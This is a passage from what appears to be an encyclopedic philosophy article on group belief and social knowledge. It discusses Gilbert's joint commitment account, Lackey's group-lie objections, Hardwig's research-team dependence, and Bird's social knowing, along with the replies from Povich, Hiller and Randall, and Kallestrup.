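Many critics agree that Gilbert has described something real but deny that it is belief. They draw on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. For instance, a lawyer who believes her client is guilty doesn't accept this in her closing argument. Cohen concluded that organisations accept things but have no beliefs, since they have no feelings.

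Later critics, including K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Raul Hakli, mostly focused less on feelings and more on the will. People can't decide to believe that it is raining, because what they believe depends on how things seem to them, given their evidence. But they can decide to accept something, and they can do so because it is useful. Roz's agreement with Mark looks like acceptance, because she chose to agree and did so for a reason unrelated to whether defensive wars are justified.

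Gilbert replies that the critics confuse the members with the group. Roz's wish for a quiet life helped cause the pair's view, but that doesn't make it the pair's reason for holding it. Gilbert and Pilchman make a similar point about the will. Six strangers are sitting in a train compartment when one says it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur their assent. They now collectively believe that it is stuffy, but they were not a group before this, so no group could have chosen the belief. The critics define acceptance as something that must come from the will of whoever accepts, so this belief cannot be acceptance.

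A group that already exists might still choose a belief. In Gilbert's example, Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe that their future is bright. Gilbert points out that they don't believe it as a couple until one of them says something like "Our future is indeed bright!" and the other agrees. Hakli answers that this second step requires nothing special, so the couple can form the view at will. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that the couple might be interrupted or lose interest, but they allow that Hakli may be right. In that case, they say, group belief may be neither belief nor acceptance in the critics' sense. Philosophers developed both concepts by thinking about individuals, and neither is guaranteed to fit groups.

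De Ridder finds this too convenient. Anyone who thinks that belief is involuntary in people but voluntary in groups should explain the difference. The train case doesn't explain it, since the passengers could just as easily have agreed that the compartment was pleasantly fresh, whatever the air was like. That matters more than whether a group existed beforehand to make the choice, because the point of calling belief involuntary is that it responds to evidence.

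Townsend thinks the trouble with Gilbert's definition lies in what the members commit to. Under it, they commit to *believing* p as a body, and they can have excellent reasons to do so that have no bearing on whether p is true. A tobacco company, for example, might do better business if it believed that smoking doesn't cause cancer. If it committed itself to that belief for business reasons, it would have considered only whether the belief was a good one to have. Townsend therefore proposes that people collectively believe p if and only if they are jointly committed *to p as true*, which requires them to have settled the question of whether p is true.

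Townsend illustrates this with an example from Gilbert. The delegates of three allied states all want to stop bombing a country, each for private reasons. In their meeting, they instead discuss whether the bombing is likely to achieve the alliance's goal, and conclude that it isn't. The reasons they give one another are the right kind for a belief, unlike their private motives. Townsend accepts that Roz and Mark probably don't have a collective belief on his definition. A practical difficulty with his version is that delegates who weren't seriously considering the question could have exactly the same discussion.

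### Group lies

Lackey uses a similar case for a different objection. In Oxford University Press' *Group belief*, she describes a slightly fictionalised Philip Morris whose directors all believe that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company says so in its advertising. The company seems to be lying, which requires saying something it believes to be false. On Gilbert's account, however, the directors' agreement makes the official position the company's belief, so the company would be speaking sincerely.

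She adds a case of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech without concern for truth. After the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP's managers jointly accept that the chemicals they are spraying are safe. They do this to protect the company's money and reputation, without regard for whether the chemicals are safe. Again, Gilbert's account implies that BP believes what it says.

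De Ridder agrees with Lackey that Gilbert's account can't be defended by saying that the tobacco directors first commit to the truth and then commit to spreading the opposite. The directors could adopt the false position without ever jointly committing to the true one, and the BP managers had no earlier view to hide.

In *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, Schwengerer (2022) denies that Philip Morris is lying in Lackey's case. He thinks people are right to blame the company, but for forming its belief badly. If the scientific studies are part of the company's evidence, it believes something that its own evidence contradicts. If the directors have agreed to disregard the studies, the company lacks evidence it ought to have. This explains why the company is at fault, but it seems to identify the wrong fault. Believing something against the evidence is careless or irrational,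 whereas these directors chose the company's position so that smokers would believe something the directors knew was false.

De Ridder instead changes the account by requiring the operative members to believe that the procedure behind their joint commitment is reliable, meaning that it is likely to give a true answer on this occasion. They don't have to have thought about it, as long as they would say yes if asked. He doesn't require them all to believe p themselves, because that would give up the idea that a group can believe what no member does. The directors of Philip Morris fail this test because they know that their way of choosing a position has nothing to do with finding the truth. A group that is biased without realising it can pass, as it should, since biased people have beliefs too. The change also helps with the first objection, because members can't believe at will that a procedure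 is reliable.

A referee suggested that directors who know the dangers of smoking could get around the condition by agreeing to defer to a respected academic who doubts those dangers. De Ridder replies that the company is still lying if the directors consider the academic's opinion on this topic misleading, because they then don't believe that deferring to him is reliable here. If they really think that he knows better, De Ridder says, the company believes what he says, and most of the directors would probably come to believe it too.

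More generally, members who think a procedure is likely to give the right answer have a reason to believe whatever answer it gives. They can still reject the answer if they think the procedure went wrong by bad luck, or if they can't bring themselves to agree, but de Ridder concedes that groups whose members all disagree with the group's belief will be rarer than Gilbert supposed. The pot committee may not be such a group. If its members think scientific dating gives wildly wrong ages, they don't regard their own procedure as reliable, so on de Ridder's account the committee doesn't believe its conclusion.

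Lackey's own account requires a significant share of the operative members to believe what the group believes. Ball agrees in *Critical Notice* that a theory must distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies, but points out that a non-summative theory could in principle do this. De Ridder's condition is an example, since it restricts what members think about the procedure but leaves them some room to reject the result.

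### Scientific communities

Gilbert has also used her account to explain why scientists can be slow to change their minds. In a paper from 2000, she argued that scientists who are jointly committed to a theory have an obligation not to question it, which may lead them to ignore evidence against it. Outsiders share few of these commitments, which would explain why they sometimes bring about changes that insiders don't.

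The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen challenged this explanation in 2017. She thinks it is hard to test and that there is a simpler one: training teaches scientists to see problems in a certain way, so people with different training may notice what they miss. Gilbert replied in *Scientists Are People Too* that if two people form a collective belief just by agreeing that it is a lovely day, scientists must form a great many as they talk about their work.

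Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, accepts this for small groups such as research teams, but doubts that it holds for whole scientific communities. Her best candidate for a belief held by a whole community comes from a 1994 US National Institutes of Health conference on diagnosing and treating ulcers. A panel of 14 experts heard presentations from 22 researchers, took comments from the audience and wrote a statement of its view. Andersen thinks it plausible that the wider research community tacitly let this stand as its own view. But such conferences are rare, and most disciplines have none. The panel also presented its statement as a "snapshot in time", which would do little to discourage researchers from looking for contrary evidence.

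Elsewhere, she argues, communities have little reason to make joint commitments. By the time experts have tested a claim and broadly agree on it, most of their colleagues believe it anyway, and it is unclear what a joint commitment would add. Kristina Rolin has suggested that it would let scientists rely on assumptions they can't personally defend, because the relevant experts would be obliged to defend them. Andersen doubts that a whole community would take on such obligations, or could work out which assumptions the obligations covered.

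Even if communities did form these commitments, their effects would be difficult to observe, because scientists resist evidence against textbook claims whether or not they have made such a commitment. And if joint commitments are as common as Gilbert thinks, scientists are presumably also committed to sharing evidence against accepted theories. Someone who finds such evidence then has to break one of the two commitments, and Gilbert's theory doesn't imply that they will choose to withhold the evidence.

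This objection applies more to Gilbert's explanation of scientific change than to her definition of group belief. But it suggests that the definition fits a committee or a conversation much better than a large, scattered community. When people say that physicists believe in the Higgs boson, they may just mean that most physicists do.

### Views that nobody has adopted

Andersen's argument also relies on the theory's general claim that members normally have to be aware of a joint commitment to have one. The two museum guards have no joint commitment to the view that Mara was on duty, because neither has ever suggested it to the other.

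The exception is a commitment made in advance, such as one to accept a leader's views, which can bind members to a view they haven't yet heard. Gilbert and Pilchman set such cases aside as special, but an agreement to adopt whatever a computer calculates would presumably work the same way. If the 47 members of the population commission had made such an agreement, the commission could believe that the birth rate was rising before anybody had read the result, though the members would still have to know about the agreement.

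Ball describes a case with even less awareness, in which an organisation has a written policy for a rare situation. Its author has left and no current member has read it, but if the situation arises, they will look up the policy and follow it. Ball suggests that the organisation may already believe, and even know, what to do, and he compares looking up the policy to a person recalling something. Gilbert could perhaps agree, if the members have committed themselves to the organisation's policies whatever they contain. But the museum's guards never agreed to stand by whatever the software wrote in the unopened file, so on Gilbert's account the museum has no belief about who was on duty until someone reads Mara's name and the people who can speak for the museum adopt it as their view.

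## From Hardwig's research teams in 1985 to Bird's social knowing

Gilbert's account requires people to have openly taken up a view together, and much scientific work doesn't fit that description. Dozens of specialists may contribute to a result that none of them could check from beginning to end, and strangers then rely on it in their own research. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked who knows such a result. Alexander Bird (2010) went further and argued that a scientific community can know something that every living scientist has forgotten.

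### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. They sent a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center to measure how often it produced short-lived "charmed" particles. One of them, William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. The West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years on its share, roughly a third of the data.

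No single author could have done all this, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. The few who drafted it knew the data best, but even they relied on the others to correct the draft, and the team met to argue about the analysis. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that their result might require. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machines. Starting again alone would also have been pointless, since Bugg expected another team to have a much better technique within three years.

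Hardwig admits that this case is extreme, but he thinks all complex research involves the same dependence. When scientists cite an earlier result as a premise, they usually haven't repeated the experiment behind it. According to Hardwig, if a scientist B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B can rationally believe p, even if B couldn't follow A's reasons.

Hardwig denies, however, that B has *evidence* for p. Once A has done the studies, B's hearing about A does not make the case for p any stronger. If another expert has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against it, not B's trust in A. Many people would still call an expert's word evidence, because experts are right more often than laypeople. Hardwig replies that most of his argument holds if one grants only that B's reasons depend on A's.

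He then sets out a small version of the physics team. A knows m, and B knows n. C learns m from A and knows that m implies o. D learns n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p. E learns p from D. Neither D nor E has checked m, n or o. Hardwig considers three answers to the question of who knows p:

- *Nobody knows it.* This would mean that cooperative research seldom produces knowledge. Hardwig leaves it to any "courageous enough epistemologist" and finds it unattractive.
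- *D and E know it.* In that case a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it.
- *The five of them know it as a community.* D and E may then say "we know that p", but neither may say "I know that p".

Hardwig doesn't commit to either of the last two, but he suggests that it may be easier to accept that the community is the knower. This view preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence for it, but it means that the knower is sometimes not a person. He thinks this may be part of what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce meant by treating the community of inquirers as the primary knower.

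The second answer is less strange than Hardwig makes it sound. Anyone who thinks that people regularly gain knowledge from testimony will say that D and E know p in much the same way that most people know the distance to the moon. On that view, the physics team gives no special reason to believe in group knowers. D and E also believe p, whereas neither museum guard believes the corresponding claim about Mara. So Hardwig's example challenges the idea that a knower must have the evidence, but it leaves open whether there can be knowledge that is in nobody's mind.

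### Dr Q and Dr N

Bird took up that possibility in *Social Knowing* (2010) with two imaginary scientists, whose cases Povich retells in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. Dr Q, a recluse, makes a discovery and dies with her results hidden. Dr N publishes hers in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. In Bird's view, the scientific community still knows what Dr N found even though no individual does, but it never knew what Dr Q found, although she did.

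Bird uses the case of Dr Q to argue that an individual's knowledge is not enough for the community to know something, and the case of Dr N to argue that it isn't necessary. Together the cases also count against the view that a community's knowledge supervenes on its members' minds. Once both women are dead and Dr N's colleagues have forgotten her work, nobody has either finding in mind, yet on Bird's view the community knows Dr N's and not Dr Q's. The only relevant difference is that libraries hold Dr N's article, which matters to Bird because publication makes a finding accessible to other scientists. In his version somebody eventually rediscovers the article, but Povich points out that Bird's view only requires that somebody could.

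Most philosophers could accept what Bird says about Dr Q, since even a summative account may require more than one member to know. Dr N is the controversial case. Chemists look up the melting points of obscure compounds in reference tables, and it would be odd if chemists as a group stopped knowing one of them when the last chemist to remember it forgot. But those chemists know that the table exists and what kind of information it contains, whereas nobody remembers that Dr N's article exists. Lackey argues that the community is therefore only in a position to know what Dr N discovered.

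### Outputs, filters and uses

According to Bird, a community that can know things has three features:

1. It characteristically produces outputs that are *propositional*, which means that they state that something is so.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make these outputs true, or at least more likely to be true.
3. The outputs serve as inputs to collective action or to further inquiry, including the community's own.

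Science has all three features, as Hiller and Randall explain. Its main outputs are publications. Peer review and other standards filter them, and governments and later researchers use them. Bird also requires that the members who need the information be able to get it, although the general public need not. Bird didn't present these conditions as a strict definition. Lackey turned them into one, on which a community knows p if and only if p is true, the community has the three features, and p is accessible to the members who need it. Povich accepts that version as a fair statement of Bird's view.

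These conditions mostly concern how the community works in general. Nobody is using Dr N's article, so it isn't contributing to any action or inquiry. It can qualify only because it came from a system whose articles normally do contribute.

The second condition is general in the same way, which is a problem because a mechanism can have the function of promoting truth and still be bad at it. If half of what a journal printed were false, a true article in it could still meet the conditions as stated, but a reader who believed it only because the journal had printed it would hardly know that it was true. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, addresses this by requiring the filters to be reliable enough for knowledge. He also requires only that an output *can* be used, which fits the case of Dr N better.

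Even some of Bird's allies criticize the access requirement. Hiller and Randall argue that access isn't necessary for group knowledge, or sufficient when added to the other conditions. They care more about whether the group's way of handling information works properly for its purposes. If a system acted on results automatically, for example, it might not matter whether any member could look them up.

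Before the guards use the shift log, the museum doesn't meet Bird's conditions for socially knowing that Mara was on duty. The guards have distributed knowledge of it, but no output names her. Once the software has written her name in the file, there is an output. Bird could then say that the museum knows, provided that the software is reliable, the museum normally acts on such files and the staff who need this one can open it.

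### A knower modelled on a person

Bird calls this knowledge because it is analogous to an individual's knowledge. According to Povich, the three conditions are the social counterparts of what knowledge does and requires in an individual. A person's senses and reasoning produce beliefs, tend to produce true ones, and give the person something to act on and think with. If this role is what matters, publications can fill it for a community without otherwise resembling beliefs. Dr N's article would then be like a fact that someone learned years ago and hasn't thought about since.

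Hiller and Randall find the analogy helpful but think it can mislead. People face all sorts of situations, whereas most groups have a few limited aims and are structured to match. A group may therefore be able to use what it knows only in the circumstances it was set up for. Their example is the warship USS Palau, whose navigation the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described in 1995. As they tell it, each member of the team supplies a piece of information and no member knows the ship's position, yet together they steer the ship correctly. Polling the sailors about where they are would reveal very little, but the team doesn't use the information that way.

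Bird also has to say which collections of people can be knowers. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird (2014) asks when a collection of individuals is more than the sum of its members. He draws on research into distributed cognition, of which the Palau is a famous example, and on the sociology of Émile Durkheim. In 1893 Durkheim argued that modern societies hold together largely because their members do different jobs and so need one another, and less because the members are alike. Bird thinks the division of intellectual labour holds science together in the same way. An experimenter who can't build detectors, prove the theorems or repeat everyone else's measurements depends on people who can, and this dependence binds them into a single social subject. Hardwig had treated this dependence as a problem about who has the evidence, but Bird uses it to explain why there is a group at all.

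Bird's appeal to mutual dependence makes it much easier for a large community to know things than it is on Gilbert's account. Scientists on different continents don't have to express readiness to commit themselves to anything, so Andersen's doubts about community-wide joint commitments don't arise. But mutual dependence is very common. Physicists also depend on bakers and bus drivers, and Durkheim was describing whole societies. Bird's other conditions help narrow down which groups qualify, since bakers don't mainly produce statements or check them for truth, but it remains unclear how much dependence a group needs.

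### *Knowing Science* and its reviewers

Bird made the idea part of a general theory of science in *Knowing Science* (2022). He argues that science aims at knowledge, specifically social knowing, and makes progress by adding to it. Jhun (2025), in a review also titled *Knowing Science*, mentions a new example from the book, based on the story of the emperor's new clothes. Everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but there is no social knowledge that he is. This goes further than the case of Dr Q, because all the members know the fact and the group still doesn't.

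Logicians could explain the emperor's case differently. Each person in the crowd knows that the emperor is naked but can't tell whether the others know it too, so the fact isn't common knowledge until the child shouts. Someone who denies that crowds know anything can accept this explanation, so the example supports Bird only if one already finds it natural to speak of what the crowd knows.

Jhun is sympathetic to the book but doubts that its account extends far beyond Bird's chosen examples. Bird takes for granted that knowledge is propositional, which isn't obvious to her. She also thinks that parts of science are messier than he allows. The economist Irving Fisher, for instance, looked for a price index formula that would satisfy every condition he thought desirable, found that the conditions conflicted, and settled for formulas good enough to be useful. It is hard to say which true statement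 a community comes to know when it adopts such a formula.

Ross, in another review titled *Knowing Science*, has a related worry about craft. He is an experimental economist, and much of what his laboratory knows is how to make measurements and estimates properly. He doubts that this can be separated from the statements the laboratory publishes. He thinks Bird's account could include craft, because craft also goes into the scientific record and good reviewers examine it. That may be true of the part that can be written down. But a technique that can only be taught by demonstration would be lost with the last person who had learned it, however many articles mentioned it. Forgetting would therefore do more damage to such a technique than to Dr N's finding.

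Ross agrees with Bird that scientific knowledge doesn't supervene on what individuals know, but he isn't persuaded by the analogy with individual belief. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he regards belief as a social construct. On this view, people talk about belief for purposes that vary and change, so belief has no fixed function on which to model a community's knowledge. He thinks Bird doesn't need the analogy, since the historical cases in the book are convincing by themselves. He even wonders whether individual scientists have scientific knowledge at all, or only use and protect the knowledge that science has. Without the analogy, however, it is harder to answer a critic who says that Dr N's article stores information that can be called knowledge only figuratively.

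*Functioning but aimless science* (2024) is more hostile to the book. It criticizes Bird's view of what science is for, and lists the failure of supervenience among the notable claims that might be right or wrong independently of the rest. One could also reject group knowers outright. In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg argue that saying a scientific community understands something is a loose way of indicating how the community helps individual scientists to understand. They are discussing understanding, but one could treat knowledge the same way. "Science knows what Dr N found" would then mean that science has made it possible for scientists to find it out.

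### Whether philosophers know anything together

Pharr applies the account to a community he knows well, specialists in analytic philosophy, particularly epistemologists and metaphysicians. Bird's main example of a community with social knowledge is semiconductor physicists, and Pharr asks whether these philosophers are similar enough to them to have it too. He considers only whether the philosophers' communities are sufficiently *functionally integrated*, meaning that the parts depend on one another and work together to produce results, and leaves aside how reliable their methods are.

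Pharr finds three differences between philosophers and the physicists, although the two groups seem similar at first. Philosophers specialise, referee one another's papers and build on one another's distinctions, and computer scientists have used logics that some philosophers devised.

The first concerns the division of labour. Most papers in the physicists' journals have between two and 20 authors, who combine their separate work into one result, while most in the philosophers' journals have a single author, who uses other people's work to improve their own.

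Philosophers also share fewer standards for judging results. Pharr cites a 2020 survey in which about 38% of epistemologists leaned towards internalism about justification and about 37% towards its main rival, externalism. More than 75% of epistemologists supported the same answer on only two of ten questions about epistemology, and metaphysicians reached that level of agreement on two questions out of 28. Semiconductor physicists have firmer grounds for accepting or rejecting a colleague's work because they can rely on a large body of agreed theorems, measured effects, units and laboratory techniques.

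The last difference is that other fields usually draw on an individual's work in philosophy, such as Amartya Sen's on welfare, whereas the physicists' contributions to chips and particle accelerators are mostly collective. Pharr concludes that these philosophical communities probably don't have social knowledge yet, though they could acquire it by working more like the physicists. He doesn't think experiments are essential. Pure mathematicians may well have social knowledge, because they largely agree on what counts as a proof.

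The conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because Pharr presents Bird's conditions as jointly sufficient for social knowledge, and a group that fails a sufficient condition may still have the knowledge in some other way. He also admits that neither Bird nor others with similar views say how much integration is enough. The number of authors is a doubtful measure of integration, since a lone author can depend heavily on other people's results, and Dr N herself seems to have published alone. The disagreement among referees is stronger evidence. If they can't agree on what would make a paper's argument sound, publication does little to separate true conclusions from false ones. But Pharr had meant to set aside doubts about the filters.

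### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a real case in 1986 that tests the limits of Bird's view. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes small blood vessels tighten so much that blood stops reaching the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet* describes how Swanson found a few reports that patients with the condition had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked through research on blood that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no published paper had proposed.

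Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood with 34 on how similar blood changes might relieve Raynaud's, and showed that no citations marked the connection between them. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, explain that the term describes the published record, so someone may have had the idea privately without any sign of it in print. Like Faulkner, they appeal to Popper's objective knowledge, which can contain things that no person knows.

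Doctors at Albany Medical College soon reported a trial with 32 patients, which Swanson took as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The full results, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), show that after six weeks of fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from about 31 minutes to about 47. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, benefited. The trial was small, and a recent review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites it for the cautious statement that fish oil may reduce the severity of symptoms.

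By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven such connections, including one between magnesium deficiency and migraine that more than 12 research groups later supported. They think there are far more, because the number of possible links between specialities grows much faster than the number of articles.

In 1985, the medical community did not know that fish oil helps with Raynaud's, because the evidence didn't establish that. Thinner blood might have made no difference to patients' fingers, and Swanson and Smalheiser themselves say that combining two literatures draws attention to a possible link without proving it. The weaker claim that fish oil was a promising treatment to test is a better candidate for social knowledge. The published articles supported this claim, and someone who had read both sets could have worked it out.

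Even so, Bird's conditions suggest that the community didn't know it. No article stated the claim, no referee had assessed it, and nobody could have looked it up. Dr N's finding had been published, refereed and available to look up before people forgot it. The analogy with a person gives the same result. Someone may know that the last bus leaves at ten and that the film ends at half past ten, but not realise that they will miss the bus until they put the two facts together. Forgetting for a moment when the bus leaves is a different kind of lapse. The concept of distributed knowledge, which includes conclusions that nobody has drawn, doesn't distinguish between the two.

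Access alone can't explain why the two cases differ. The link to fish oil was hard to find. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the unstated links to Raynaud's by how many connections they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. But an article that nobody remembers, in a database of millions, might be just as hard to find. If only ease of access mattered, the community would know some conclusions that nobody had drawn and fail to know some that it had published. Bird needs the requirement of an output to distinguish the cases, which means that a person or a process must already have drawn the conclusion.

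That process might be partly automatic. Bird expects knowledge without awareness to become more common as scientists automate more of their work, and suggests that the Large Hadron Collider may already be an example. Swanson and Smalheiser's software would not have been enough, because it listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and an expert still had to see what those words implied. A program that wrote "fish oil may help patients with Raynaud's" into a database would produce the kind of output that Bird requires, but the community would also need a reliable way to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

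## Lackey's objections to social knowing from 2014 and the replies

On Bird's account, a scientific community can know what Dr N found even after every living scientist has forgotten it. In *Socially extended knowledge* (2014), Lackey objected that such a community couldn't rationally act on the result, and that Bird has no good explanation of how contrary beliefs would affect what it knows. She developed both objections in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2020). The replies have preserved some forms of social knowing, but also changed the view that Bird's allies defend.

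### Knowledge and action

The objection about action uses two principles, which Povich quotes:

- *The knowledge-action principle*: someone knows p only if it is epistemically rational for them to act as if p.
- *The member-action principle*: a group does something only if at least one of its members does something that helps to cause it.

Here "epistemically rational" concerns only whether the agent has good enough grounds for relying on p. Someone who knows that a bridge is safe may have other reasons to avoid it, but she doesn't need to inspect it before crossing.

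Let d be Dr N's result, and suppose that the safety of a certain drug depends on it. Lackey's argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the scientific community knows d, although no living scientist is aware of it.
2. By the knowledge-action principle, it is epistemically rational for the community to act as if d, for example by approving the drug.
3. By the member-action principle, the community can approve the drug only if some member does something that helps to bring this about.
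4. No member is aware of d, so the members who approved the drug would have no grounds for thinking it safe. If they were right, it would be by luck.
5. It is therefore not epistemically rational for the community to approve the drug.
6. This contradicts step 2, so the community doesn't know d.

Step 5 follows from the two principles only if we also assume that a group has no grounds for an action when the members who carry it out have none. Anyone who thinks that groups can know what their members don't has little reason to accept that assumption. Povich doubts that it is always irrational to act as if something is true while unaware of it, but he grants the point and answers Lackey differently.

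He thinks "acting as if p" can mean two things. A person acts *in accordance with* p if she does what would make sense given p, whatever her reason. She acts *on* p only if her knowledge of p helps to cause what she does. Suppose a driver knows that a bridge is closed but isn't thinking about it, and turns off just before the bridge because she needs petrol. She has acted in accordance with what she knows, but she hasn't acted on it.

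According to Povich, knowing p makes it rational to act on p, but not to act merely in accordance with p. In Lackey's version of the case, Dr N's article plays no part in the decision to approve the drug, so the community acts merely in accordance with d. That is irrational, but a person who knew d and made the decision without drawing on it would be just as irrational, so the irrationality doesn't show that the community doesn't know d.

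Povich still has to explain how a community could act on d when nobody is aware of it. He imagines a reliable program, built by scientists, that searches old publications for results that meet certain statistical standards. It sends Dr N's result to a second program, which recommends developing a drug, and somebody clicks "approve" without having heard of d. The click satisfies the member-action principle, and Dr N's article has helped to cause the decision.

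The example shows that both principles are compatible with group knowledge that no member is aware of. It gives less support to Bird's original case, because Dr N's community has no such programs. The community can use her result only if a scientist finds and reads the article, and by then that scientist knows d. Lackey can say that the community also comes to know d only then.

### A report that no member has read

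The UN Population Commission is more like the community with Povich's programs. Its computer combined the members' data and reported to the *New York Times* that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States was rising, a result that no member had seen. If the commission knows this and has announced it, a group can both know and act without any member being aware of it.

Lackey doubts that the commission has done anything. Hiller and Randall report that she compares the computer's message to a lift door opening, which is automatic and not an action. One reply is that the commission, unlike a lift, is an agent, but Hiller and Randall admit that this isn't enough, since people are agents and their hiccups still aren't actions. Povich thinks the answer depends on how to read the member-action principle. The members helped to *cause* the announcement by typing in their data, but nothing any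 of them did was *part* of making it. He prefers the stricter reading, on which the announcement doesn't seem to be a group action.

Lackey also doubts that the commission would act on the computer's result. Suppose it votes on whether to increase funding for programmes for Latinos. The members have no evidence that the birth rate is rising, so she expects them to vote no. The result would then have no effect on the vote, which is odd if the commission knows the result.

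Hiller and Randall reply that knowledge guides action only in suitable circumstances. A person who has to answer a question without time to think may get it wrong even though she knows the answer. A vote based on what the commission's members happen to have in mind is similarly unsuitable, as is polling the sailors of the USS Palau about the ship's position.

Hiller and Randall then describe a vote that would suit the commission better. Before anyone has collated the data, the members agree that the commission will vote for more funding if the birth rate is rising and against it if it is falling. An intern who has seen none of the figures later presses the button for whichever vote the agreement requires. Hiller and Randall think the natural explanation of a vote for more funding is that the commission learned that the birth rate was rising.

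Another explanation is that the members know what they agreed to, and the computer makes the vote depend on the birth rate, as a thermostat makes the heating depend on the temperature. Few people would say that a household with a thermostat knows the living room has dropped below 18 degrees while everyone is asleep. The commission's arrangement is much more elaborate, but it isn't obvious why that would make a reading count as knowledge.

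Another of Lackey's cases persuaded Hiller and Randall to give up part of Bird's view. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. A second, who lives next door to the family, saw Jimmy leave home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third saw a child of that age in the same kind of T-shirt walking with a man in a park. None knows what the others know. Together they could easily work out that the child in the park was probably Jimmy, so if accessible information were enough for group knowledge, the police department would already know this, but it seems more accurate to say that it *should* have known.

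Hiller and Randall agree, and they change the case to show what was missing. In their version, all officers must file their reports in a central system, which combines them, turns on a light and prints the conclusion. A clerk gives the printout to the mayor without reading it. They think the department then knows where Jimmy probably is, and people can blame it if it does nothing. But they think the department doesn't know if the system has broken down without anyone noticing, even though the officers' minds are the same in both cases.

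For Hiller and Randall, then, a group knows p only if it has a structure for gathering or collating information of that kind and the structure is working properly. The standard for working properly depends on the group's purpose. Police looking for a child need conclusions quickly, whereas a scientific article can sit in a library for decades because researchers expect to search the indexes when they need something. A clue in an old police archive might be just as easy to find as Dr N's article, but if officers don't routinely search the archive, the police don't know what the clue reveals. Two groups could therefore have equally good access to the same information while only one of them knows it. Hiller and Randall accept this consequence, although they admit it is somewhat counterintuitive.

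### Knowing and being in a position to know

Lackey describes Dr N's community as merely being in a position to know d. She compares it to someone who has an unopened letter from a friend confessing to a crime. The person could find out about the crime by opening the letter but doesn't yet know about it.

Povich objects that this comparison assumes what Lackey has to prove. The letter contains information that its owner has never had, whereas Bird thinks the community already has Dr N's result. Povich compares Dr N's article to a memory that a person isn't currently recalling. On this comparison, the individual scientists are in a position to know d, and the community knows it.

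The letter is a poor match for the article, which referees and a few other scientists once read. A closer match would be a letter that someone read years ago, put in a drawer and forgot. But most people would probably say she no longer knows what was in it, unless the drawer counts as part of her memory. So correcting the comparison doesn't help Bird much, because he still needs a reason to treat a library as a community's memory when a drawer isn't part of a person's.

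Kallestrup explains what is missing by distinguishing a dispositional belief from a disposition to believe. Someone still believes that she lives at her address when she isn't thinking about it, because the information is in her memory. She may also be disposed to believe that a neighbour has moved, in that she would believe it if somebody told her, but she doesn't believe it yet. Knowledge requires at least a dispositional belief. Nobody has Dr N's result in memory, so Kallestrup thinks the scientific community is only disposed to believe it.

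Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, reply that groups can have dispositional beliefs outside their members' heads. They borrow the philosopher Rik Peels's distinction between *dormant* beliefs, which somebody has stored and can recall, and *tacit* beliefs, which she has never considered but could very easily infer. A group still believes what is in its archives during a network failure that will take days to repair, because dormant beliefs don't have to be easy to recall. Tacit beliefs do have to be easy to infer, so a team of mathematicians who will need three years to prove a theorem don't believe it in their first week, even if everything they need follows from what they already know.

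This reply may make group knowledge too easy to attain. Kallestrup (2023), in *Regarding Dispositional Belief*, imagines a Wikipedia Society that aims to amass as much information from Wikipedia as possible using electronic devices. The society has a working structure for gathering this information. If having such a structure is enough for knowledge, the society knows every truth in Wikipedia before anyone has looked anything up. Kallestrup calls this an "epistemic explosion".

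Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and "Epistemic Explosion"*, agree that the society doesn't know all this. They note that they offered their conditions as necessary for knowledge, not sufficient, and they add the condition that the group must possess the information. A group possesses information if it has stored the information in a form it can use, in its own archives or devices or in its members' memories, or if the information obviously follows from something stored there. The Wikipedia Society doesn't meet this condition because it only has a connection to somebody else's servers.

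They then consider a society that has downloaded the whole of Wikipedia to a computer at its headquarters and printed it out. Kallestrup denies that this society knows everything it has downloaded. Hiller and Randall think it does, just as a person with perfect recall of an encyclopedia would know what was in it.

The new condition fits badly with the rest of their view, as they acknowledge. They are functionalists about knowledge, meaning they think something is knowledge because of what it does. With a dependable internet connection, the first society can do almost everything the second can, so it is hard to see why the computer's location should matter.

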